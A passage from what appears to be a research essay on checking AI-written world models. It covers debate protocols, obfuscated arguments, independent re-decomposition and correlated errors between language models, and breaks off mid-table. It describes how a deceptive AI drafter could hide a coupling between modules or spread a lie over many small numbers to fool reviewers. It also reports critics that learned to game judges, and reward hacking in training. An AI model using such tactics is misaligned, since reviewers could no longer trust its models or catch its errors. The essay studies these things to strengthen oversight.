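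The reviewers could then face something close to an obfuscated argument. If one of the 4,950 statements for a hundred modules is false and the reviewers can investigate 50 of them at random, they have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. They should do better, since experts can guess which modules are likely to affect each other. Obfuscated arguments are hard because nobody can guess where the flaw is.

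### Who knows about the error?

With an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows why, whereas a deceptive drafter may know exactly which dependence it left out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* mentions a human example, Robert Moses, who drafted laws for New York State without holding elected office. He put a few key phrases in the laws that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't realise it.

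A debate should work well against such a drafter. The two debaters would normally be copies of the same model, so the opponent would know what the drafter knows and could point to the missing dependence. This assumes that the opponent tries to win instead of cooperating with the drafter.

Debate is a better defence against lies about boundaries than against honest mistakes, because a copy of the drafter may well overlook the same mistake. A mistake that both overlook is worse than an obfuscated argument in one respect, because nobody suspects that the conclusion is wrong.

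A dishonest drafter could also use real obfuscation. Suppose a pump fails with probability 0.01 a month, and the drafter wants the model to predict 0.005. It could list 50 possible causes of failure and give each a probability of 0.0001. If 49 of these numbers are right and the remaining cause has a true probability of 0.0051, the true total is 0.01. The drafter doesn't need to know which number is wrong, only that the total is too low. To find the wrong number, a reviewer might have to study each cause separately, and even the most common cause would make a single pump fail only about once in 16 years.

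### Checking against the world

The pump example also shows an advantage that world models have over arguments. Reviewers can ignore the 50 causes and count failures. In a year, 1,000 pumps of this type would fail about 120 times, while the model predicts 60. That difference is enough for the reviewers to reject the model, even though it doesn't show where the error is. An honest debater who can say only that there is an error somewhere often has no such evidence.

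The way reviewers score predictions can reward overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano give the example of an event that happens 98 percent of the time. If the judge favours whoever gave the higher probability to what actually happened, a debater who says 99.99 percent will beat an honest one 98 percent of the time. Their solution was a scoring rule that severely penalises confident mistakes. With a logarithmic penalty, for instance, the honest debater would lose about 0.10 points on average and the overconfident one about 0.18. A drafter that understates rare risks would also look right in nearly every month, so reviewers should score it with the same kind of rule.

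Data help less when the dangerous event is rare. Even with the true risk of 0.0032 a month, ten years of records from the hospital would probably contain no blackout. Data may also come from conditions that hide the error. Barnes described a similar difficulty when she explained *imitative generalization* to Filan. In this method, people judge readable hypotheses by how plausible they are and how well they fit the data. In her example, every husky in the training pictures is standing in snow. "A husky is a fluffy, wolf-like dog" and "a husky is a picture with a lot of snow" fit the pictures equally well, and only a person's background knowledge favours the first. Records from cool summers would similarly fit both a power grid model that includes the effect of heat and one that leaves it out. Barnes said nobody had a practical version of the method yet.

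### What difference does an opponent make?

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate, in which an AI faces an opponent, with "consultancy", in which a single AI advises the judge. On coding, logic and mathematics problems, debate led to better results, but only when the judge, a weaker AI, was capable enough. Adding an opponent may therefore not help reviewers who understand too little of the world model to follow the dispute.

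Training may make an opponent more important. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained language models on mathematics problems, with another model as the judge. When they trained one model alone to please the judge, its scores kept rising, but its share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. A drafter trained on reviewers' approval is in the same position as the model trained alone. However, mathematics problems have known answers, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with world models.

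An opponent also needs to be allowed to dispute the choice of module boundaries. If it can dispute only what is inside the modules, it can't win against a model in which every module is correct.

### One model for many decisions

Irving and colleagues treat each debate as a separate game about one question, whereas developers would use a world model repeatedly. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, explains his early plan for a single large model. Advanced language models would write the model, and people would verify it line by line. Developers would then use it to train an AI system and to prove that the system's strategy is safe. Parts of the model would also serve as simulators for training smaller systems. Changes to the model would be small enough for one expert in the relevant field to understand completely.

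An error between two modules could thus affect the training, the proof and the smaller systems, and the proof would not reveal it because it relies on the same model. Searching for good plans makes this worse. A planner that looks through thousands of plans for the cheapest one the model predicts is safe will tend to pick plans whose real dangers the model leaves out, because avoiding those dangers costs money and has no benefit in the model.

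Debate has this problem too, since developers would use the results of many debates to train an AI, and a trick that wins debates would shape what the AI learns. But because a world model is reused for thousands of decisions, reviewers can justify spending months on an interface, which they couldn't do for a single debate. Once somebody finds a hidden coupling, developers can correct it for every later decision.

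### Which lessons carry over?

The most useful lesson for module review is that reviewers should be able to challenge the split itself. Someone should be responsible for asking whether the whole model could be wrong even if every module is right, and should be able to block approval on that ground alone. Conditional answers are also worth borrowing from debate for reviewing backups and other safeguards that must not fail together.

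*Cross-examination*, another rule from the physics debates, may work even better with an AI drafter than with people. In an argument about melting ice, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice with its air bubble or the ice alone, depending on which step was under attack. Barnes and colleagues let the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, before it knew which meaning would be convenient. Reviewers could question copies of a drafter in the same way. In the house example, they could ask two copies where to measure the heat H, one that has seen only the boiler module and one that has seen only the house module. If one says "at the boiler" and the other says "at the radiators", the interface is wrong.

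The idea that the flaw is impossible to find carries over only partly. Nobody can find the false claim about RSA-2048 without solving a very hard mathematical problem, but many hidden couplings are easy to understand once somebody thinks of them. A long search that finds no coupling is therefore better evidence than a long search that finds no prime factor, if the searchers are good at finding couplings. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a way to test this kind of ability. An opponent makes up a problem it already knows the answer to, such as factoring a number it got by multiplying two primes, and sees whether the other debater can solve it. Reviewers could similarly plant a known coupling in a model and see who finds it. The test works only if the planted problem resembles the real ones, and the paper also shows that opponents can't always create such problems.

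Barnes and Christiano also concluded that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would be likely to find a flaw. This is possible if the argument is small, or if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and a single false one can make its conclusion wrong. A reviewer who checks 30 steps at random has a 3 percent chance of finding it. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least a tenth of the steps are false, the same 30 checks would have about a 96 percent chance of finding a false step.

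## Can debate rules penalise a fragile decomposition?

Two recent designs for debate give debaters a reason to avoid arguments that a single false step can overturn. When a conclusion depends on only a few sub-claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reward the debater less, and Li and colleagues let the opponent win outright by showing this dependence. Either rule could lead a drafter to choose less fragile decompositions. But both designs assume that true sub-claims lead to a true conclusion, which is false when there is a hidden coupling.

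### Betting on the sub-claims

In an ordinary debate, the opponent has to find the false sub-claim. In *prover-estimator debate*, the design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The debater who splits the claim is the *prover* and the opponent is the *estimator*. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim at issue is true. The prover gets a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
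2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance combines the marks into a verdict on the claim. The prover gains if the verdict differs from the earlier estimate in the direction it named, and loses if the verdict differs in the other direction.
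5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues with that. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that a number with two large prime factors is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten sub-claims is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator knows from a mathematical test that the number isn't prime, so it gives the original claim a probability of 0. It treats each sub-claim as equally likely to be the false one, so it gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. These estimates are consistent, and the prover gains nothing in step 4.

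The prover now has to bet on one interval. If it says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting the other way also gives zero on average. The obfuscated argument earns nothing, although nobody has found the flaw.

### Why fragile arguments earn less

Suppose instead that the number is prime and an honest prover makes the same argument. All ten sub-claims are true, but a dishonest estimator can give the same estimates as before, which are still consistent with each other and each off by only 0.1. The estimator has spread one big lie over ten small errors, and the prover can gain only 0.1 by exposing one of them. With 100 intervals, the prover could gain only 0.01.

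How much this matters depends on the *stability* of the decomposition, written ρ. A decomposition has stability ρ if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε. In the prime example ρ is 10, because ten sub-answers that are each wrong with probability 0.1 can make the conclusion wrong with probability 1.

The designers choose ρ in advance, and it sets the rewards. The small reward in step 1 is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ every round. With one split and ρ = 2, the honest prover would get 0.25 from an honest estimator. A dishonest estimator withholds the 0.25 and loses only 0.1 later, so it gains by lying. With ρ = 10, the first reward shrinks to 0.01, and an estimator that lies to avoid losing 0.01 ends up losing 0.1. The estimator then does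 better by being honest, but the honest prover's reward is so small that developers need many more debates to train on it.

The main theorem has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest prover who can answer every sub-claim, using a decomposition with stability ρ, earns an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator. *Soundness* means that for every prover, some estimator limits its average reward to the share of questions it answers correctly, divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small margin. Against that estimator, a prover that always lies can therefore earn at most the margin. Developers can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has worked.

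Soundness doesn't require stability. A fragile decomposition can cause the judge to reject a true claim, but it can't make lying advantageous on average. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relied on the protocol before the protocol was published, and named stability as one of its assumptions.

There are two problems for world models. The bound on the estimator's compute grows eightfold with every extra sub-claim in a split, so for 40 modules at once it contains a factor of about 10³⁶. Soundness also holds only on average over many questions, so developers who rely on a single world model could still have a bad one.

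### The correction of July 2026

The theorem in the 2025 version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that a sub-answer is wrong given the answers before it. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the mistake. The July 2026 revision instead uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each sub-answer is wrong on its own.

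The two definitions give different results when errors have a common cause. Suppose 400 of 600 studies support a drug, and the claim is that a majority do. The 400 rely on data from four laboratories, 100 studies each. There is a 40 percent chance that one laboratory's data are worthless, with each laboratory equally likely to be the one. Each of the 400 studies then has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. But if any one laboratory's data are worthless, support drops to 300 of 600, which is not a majority, so the conclusion has a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

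These errors don't count as small when measured by conditional probabilities, because once one study from a laboratory is known to be wrong, the other 99 are certain to be wrong too. A definition that considers only small conditional errors would therefore ignore this case and make the majority look much sturdier than it is. The corrected definition includes it and gives ρ = 4, because 40 percent is four times 10 percent. The uncorrected theorem, which was about how to catch misleading arguments, contained the same mistake that the hospital's composition rule made about heatwaves.

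### Objecting that a claim is too sensitive

Li and colleagues, including the three researchers who corrected the theorem, published a simpler protocol in 2026. A debater splits a claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. If the agreed rule doesn't turn those answers into the debater's conclusion, the debater loses at once. Otherwise the opponent calculates ρ, and the debater loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. If the debater passes both checks, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that sub-claim until a human judges the last one.

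To calculate ρ, the opponent needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-answers, but not which sub-answers are wrong. It gives each sub-answer a weight, so that the weights in every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Mathematicians call it *fractional block sensitivity*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it is equivalent to their corrected stability.

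When every sub-answer counts equally, ρ is the number of answers that the debater says support the conclusion, divided by the number that would have to be wrong to overturn it:

| The conclusion holds if | Answers said to support it | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| most of 600 studies support it | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| most of 99 papers support it | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| all 40 modules are right | 40 | 1 | 40 |
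| at least 37 of 40 modules are right | 40 | 4 | 10 |

In the first case, if the conclusion is false, at least 100 of the 400 answers are false, so an answer picked at random is false with probability at least 1/4. In the second, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, so the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Li and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of claims like the second anyway when each piece of evidence needs a fuzzy human judgement.

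The weights can also be unequal. Suppose the hospital has power if its switch works and at least one of its two supplies works. The switch gets a weight of 1 and each supply gets a weight of 1/2, so ρ is 2, although there are three sub-claims. The opponent should check the switch half the time and each supply a quarter of the time.

At each level, the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim, so over d levels it catches a lying debater with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 191 debates would give a 95 percent chance of catching the lie at least once. If every split has 600 parts, the full three-level tree has 216 million leaves.

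Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better. Their *lower bound* applies even to the best possible checker, who sees the whole tree of claims and has an honest opponent to help. If the tree has d levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who wants to be right with probability 1 − ε must ask the human judge at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ questions. For 95 percent reliability with ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 58 questions.

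The protocol is better than prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, so developers have to keep retraining the estimator as the prover changes.

### A safety claim that needs all 40 modules

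Suppose a world model has 40 modules and the claim that a plan is safe depends on all of them being right. Then ρ is 40. If one module is wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random misses it half the time. She would have to check 38 to catch it with 95 percent probability. The lower bound requires at least 36 checks for 95 percent reliability, so she could not manage with many fewer checks.

With 40 modules this is manageable, because reviewers can read all of them. It becomes a serious problem when the modules have parts of their own. If each module is right only when all 40 of its parts are, a single error in any of 1,600 parts matters. Grouping the modules doesn't help. Two groups of 20 give ρ = 2 for the first split and ρ = 20 for the second, and the product is still 40.

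If the rules require a statement about every pair of modules, a debate can at least reach a hidden coupling, but the safety claim becomes more fragile. Forty modules form 780 pairs, so the claim would depend on 820 statements, one for each module and one for each pair. If one statement were false, 20 random checks would find it only 2.4 percent of the time.

A drafter could lower ρ by leaving a safety margin. If the plan remains safe unless at least four modules are wrong, ρ falls to 10, and 20 random checks would find at least one of four wrong modules with about 95 percent probability. So a rule that rejects any decomposition with ρ above 10 would favour plans with a safety margin, which engineers want anyway. It would also reject many sound plans, because some systems need every part to work.

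The lower bound applies when the checker can learn about a sub-claim only by asking the judge. Li and colleagues say that theorists must relax this assumption to make further progress. It is probably already too pessimistic for world models, because the checker may have other information. For example, an expert may know that heat affects both the mains and the generator, and a reviewer may have failure records.

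### The rule that combines the answers

The protocol's most important assumption for module boundaries concerns the combining rule, which all parties agree on at the start. If the rule accepts a decomposition, correct sub-answers must give a correct answer to the original question, and people must be able to verify this easily. The rule may reject a valid decomposition that is hard to verify, and the debater who proposed it then loses. Prover-estimator debate also needs a combining rule that gives a correct answer whenever the sub-answers are correct.

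The proof that the opponent can catch a liar uses this assumption in its first step. If the debater's conclusion is false and the rule is correct, at least one sub-answer must be false. In the hospital example, the sub-claims are the two failure rates. Both are true, but the rule multiplies them and reaches a false conclusion. The judge will confirm whichever sub-claim the opponent picks, so the chance of catching the drafter is zero, however many debates the developers run and even if ρ is low.

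A hidden coupling is therefore an error in the combining rule, which neither protocol lets the debaters dispute, so people have to find it before the debate starts. If they notice that multiplication requires independence and reject the rule, the drafter needs a different decomposition. It could keep the claim about the mains and add the one that the safety limit requires, that the generator fails at most 10 percent of the time *when the mains has failed*. This second claim is false, and because ρ is 2, the opponent can find it half of the time in a single debate. Debate works well here, but only after people have found the coupling.

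Independence also matters for finding stable arguments in the first place. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post that introduced the first version, report that a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence. They don't know whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence can accurately say whether the three are independent, and the hospital's reviewers would have got this wrong with only two.

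### Barnes's reservations

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes said the technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims. She called the paper's title, which implies that the protocol avoids obfuscation, "a bit misleading". The 2026 revision keeps the title, though its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

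Barnes's main objection was that the difficulty had always been keeping honest arguments that are long and fragile. Safety alone is easy, because a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this throws out those honest arguments too. Barnes didn't think the new protocol could handle the examples in her original post. She saw two ways the problem might be resolved. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because there is usually a short and stable argument for anything the debaters know. Or somebody may design a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one.

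Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, asked why Barnes wasn't more encouraged. He argued that if most people hadn't realised that obfuscation affects only completeness, the result should be important news to them. He thought debate's practical value depended on how expensive it is to train with. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and said that most experiments since hers had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted studies with well-trained human judges that test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

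Barnes also remarked that the 2025 definition, as she understood it, excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition allows such arguments but penalises them, since an argument with n necessary steps has ρ = n.

Another commenter asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the design assumes two similar models, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is a different or stronger model, it may make arguments that the estimator can't counter. This is a serious limitation for world models, because developers might well use the strongest available model to draft and an older, more trusted one to check. Irving also accepted that systematic human errors can defeat the scheme before the debate rules apply. For example,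 reviewers who always overlook shared causes would approve the wrong combining rule.

### What happens when researchers train debaters

Most experiments so far use a simpler form of debate, in which one model proposes a solution and another criticises it. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to play both roles on hard competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Each training step used 512 debates, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

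The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the weak judge, debate did better than training a proposer alone to get the judge's approval, but worse than training it on the correct answers. With a stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers say they put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

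Meanwhile, after about 50 steps of the longer debates, the judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the solution in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. An opponent rewarded only for successful objections would object to sound module boundaries too, and reviewers might stop listening to it.

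*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes the same trouble, which lasted until the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Peak accuracy was then 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent with training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between those two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because nobody can tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and a hidden coupling is often subtle.

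The same researchers had a single model write its solution as short numbered steps, so that the judge could check one easy piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and later fell faster. The researchers suspect that the model put effort into the format at the expense of the mathematics. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that small, readable pieces make a judge harder to fool.

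Researchers disagree about how much the critic's own training matters. In the DeepMind experiments, a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer was no better than having no critic. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by sampling several responses and keeping the best. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

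No debater in these three studies lost for relying on a fragile decomposition. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested a setup closer to prover-estimator debate. They trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what this kind of training can teach a model. But their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they didn't test deliberately obfuscated arguments, so we can't infer much from the results about how a frontier model would do.

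A more telling problem in their transcripts is that the prover's sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, so a sub-claim could be true without bearing on the original question. The training didn't directly check whether the sub-claims together would settle the claim they replaced.

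## Would an independent second decomposition expose the error?

A debate about a world model can't address a hidden coupling until someone notices that the combining rule is wrong. One way to notice is *independent re-decomposition*, in which a second party models the same system without seeing the drafter's boundaries and reviewers compare the two models. Even if the drafter leaves heatwaves off its own interfaces, it can't control whether the second party includes them.

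Nobody seems to have published a test of this on AI-written world models. Software engineers have argued about a similar idea since the 1970s, however, and researchers have recently measured how often different language models make the same mistakes. The procedure might go like this:

1. Someone other than the drafter collects the sources, such as equipment manuals, outage records and weather data. A drafter that chose the sources could leave out the hot summers and mislead both modellers.
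2. Reviewers list the observable quantities that both models must predict. They define each one and say how large a difference they will tolerate.
3. The drafter submits its model. Only then do the developers choose the second modeller, so that the drafter can't plan around its habits.
4. The second modeller gets the sources and the safety question, but none of the drafter's modules, interfaces or variables. It chooses its own boundaries.
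5. Reviewers compare the predictions, and check whether each model says that the plan meets the safety specification. Either side can now add quantities to the list.

The second modeller has to start from the raw sources. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one AI turn the entry rules of clinical trials into a formal specification and another write a program for the same rules. A verifier then checked whether the specification and program matched. When both AIs received the same list of facts extracted from the text, their outputs matched at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. Maji didn't count this as success, because the AIs had no chance to disagree. When each AI read the original text, agreement was much lower.

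In one later case, the program passed by calling the formula it was supposed to match. Developers should therefore withhold the drafter's model rather than ask the second modeller not to copy it.

### Comparing predictions instead of structure

Two good models of a hospital can have completely different modules, so reviewers can learn little from a difference in structure. Djaffal and colleagues found that honest language models often structure the same situation differently. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in AI-written chip designs by comparing what the designs do, because designs with different code can behave identically and designs with similar code can behave differently in rare cases.

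Requiring the structures to match would also defeat the purpose. In a UCLA experiment, six programs had to output intermediate results so that researchers could compare them. The researchers admitted that this restricted the programmers' choices and proposed a rule against introducing any variable that the comparison didn't cover. In the hospital example, such a rule would prevent the second modeller from adding temperature.

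Comparing predictions exposes an error only if the list includes predictions that the error would change. Alvanaki and colleagues took a fixed set of designs and grouped those that behaved alike in tests written by a language model. When designs from four different AI families fell into the same group, they were correct 84 percent of the time if Gemini or GPT had written the tests, but only 43 percent of the time if Claude had. Some of the tests did not include the inputs on which correct and incorrect designs behave differently.

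A list that covered only how often each of the hospital's supplies fails would have the same defect. It should also cover how often they fail together and what happens in extreme conditions.

### The hospital, organised by cause

The drafter's model has one module for the mains and one for the generator. Suppose the second modeller organises its model by cause instead, with modules for weather, demand and maintenance. The weather module covers heatwaves and how hot they make the generator room. The demand module needs the temperature as an input because people use more air conditioning in hot weather. The maintenance module covers ordinary faults. The probabilities are the same as in the earlier table of heatwaves and power failures.

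Both models predict that each supply fails in 1 percent of months. But the drafter's model gives a probability of 0.0001 that both fail in the same month, and the second model gives 0.0032. The limit is 0.001, so the verdict is a pass under the drafter's model and a fail under the second.

Since the models agree about each supply alone, the disagreement must come from how the failures combine. To find the reason, reviewers can remove one cause at a time from the second model:

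| Change to the second model | Mains fails | Generator fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0032 |
| No ordinary faults | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0032 |
| Demand never rises above normal | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| No heatwaves | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000004 |

Heatwaves, rather than ordinary faults, explain the difference, and they affect the mains by raising demand. Neither temperature nor demand is on the drafter's interfaces, so the reviewers now know to ask about both.

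They don't yet know which model is right. The generator room might have its own cooling, in which case the second modeller has exaggerated the danger. Records from hot months could settle that.

Organising by cause helps here because whoever writes a weather module has to ask what the weather affects. A second modeller that also divided the hospital into mains and generator might multiply 0.01 by 0.01, just as the drafter did. But dividing by cause can also hide errors. A generator might keep running in a hot room or with a clogged air filter, but fail when both happen at once, and separate weather and maintenance modules could easily leave out that interaction.

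### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The related idea in software is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. Its promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption.

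Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides whether radar reflections show a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. They weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs on each test with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

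Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment.

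The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. In their own experiment, which used a more disciplined method, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. It also cites a NASA study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which one of the critics had worked on. That study used a method similar to the one at UCLA and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on the statistical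 question.

However, one of the critics' points matters more for world models than it did for missiles. They said that an N-version system gives a wrong answer only if the programs make *similar* errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. That is true of a launch computer, but a second world model is there to raise an alarm, and two models that are wrong in different ways will still raise one by disagreeing. The danger is that both leave out the same coupling and so give the same wrong verdict.

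Knight and Leveson also acknowledged that many faults in large systems lie in the connections between components, whereas their programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how often two modellers would overlook the same connection.

They also mention two attempts to duplicate the specification itself, which is closer to modelling the world twice. In one, researchers independently wrote two specifications and checked mathematically that they were consistent. In the other, one person wrote specifications in three languages, so the independence was "syntactic only". A second decomposition from the same drafter would also be independent only in this sense.

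Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They admitted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents running models from several companies. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in different languages and from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

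Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three using a majority vote failed 131 times. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because voting can't remove an error that most of the voters share.

### Why everyone misses the same things

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs written by people who never communicate can fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. For each input, they consider the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Separately written programs fail independently, on average, only if that share is the same for every input.

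They compare this to tossing two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. This is higher than 0.25 because the coins share the condition, even though they don't influence each other.

The same thing happens with hidden couplings, and the effect can be much larger. Suppose a fifth of all dangerous couplings are hard to notice, and every modeller misses each of these with probability 0.8. Every modeller misses each of the others with probability 0.05. Overall, a modeller misses 20 percent:

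0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

If two modellers missed couplings independently, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The true figure is 13 percent:

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13

The extra 9 percentage points are the variance of the miss rate across couplings. Hard couplings have the same effect here as heatwaves in the hospital example. When the drafter has missed a coupling, the second modeller finds it only 35 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for couplings overall. Adding a third modeller of the same kind would reduce the share of couplings that all of them miss only from 13 to about 10 percent.

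A deceptive drafter makes this worse, because it can choose which coupling to hide. If it picks one that is hard to spot, the second modeller misses it 80 percent of the time.

The two modellers share far fewer misses if they find different couplings hard. Suppose the second also has a 0.8 probability of missing each coupling in a fifth of the total, but a different fifth from the first. Both then miss only 1.75 percent of couplings, which is less than if their misses were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, cites a theory by Littlewood and Miller that allows for such gains when people deliberately choose different methods. This is a good reason to require the second modeller to organise its model differently. In the repeat of the missile experiment, changing only the agent or the programming language didn't eliminate the shared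 failures.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Different language models make different errors to some extent, but less than the number of companies selling them might suggest. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

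Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy and takes account of each model's confidence. Developers who choose the two most capable models for the job may therefore get two that make similar errors.

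Newer measurements disagree about how much it helps to change company:

- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.46 between families on a mixture of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates, which a world model needs in large numbers. Errors correlated at about 0.91 when the same small model answered twice and 0.59 between different models. Models from the same family weren't distinguishably more alike than others.
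- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* found almost no correlation, 0.12, between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a group of other models correlated at 0.90.

The conflicting results for Claude and Gemini suggest that independence depends on the task as well as the models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence and recommends measuring independence again whenever a model changes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose a pair of models in advance. They used a compression program to estimate how much the writing of 38 models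 has in common beyond character frequencies. The most different pairs had about half as much error overlap beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The association was modest, but the method doesn't need questions with known answers.

Adding models helps less than the correlations between pairs of models imply. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or about 5 percent. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on 2 percent. Some problems were too hard for every model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

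All these studies used questions, forecasts or estimates. Nobody has measured how often two language models leave out the same dependence in a world model, which is the number that matters here.

### When honest models disagree

In the worked example, the drafter and the second modeller each miss 20 percent of dangerous couplings, and both miss 13 percent. For 100 couplings, that gives:

| | Second model includes it | Second model omits it |
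|---|---|---|
| Drafter's model includes it | 73 | 7 |
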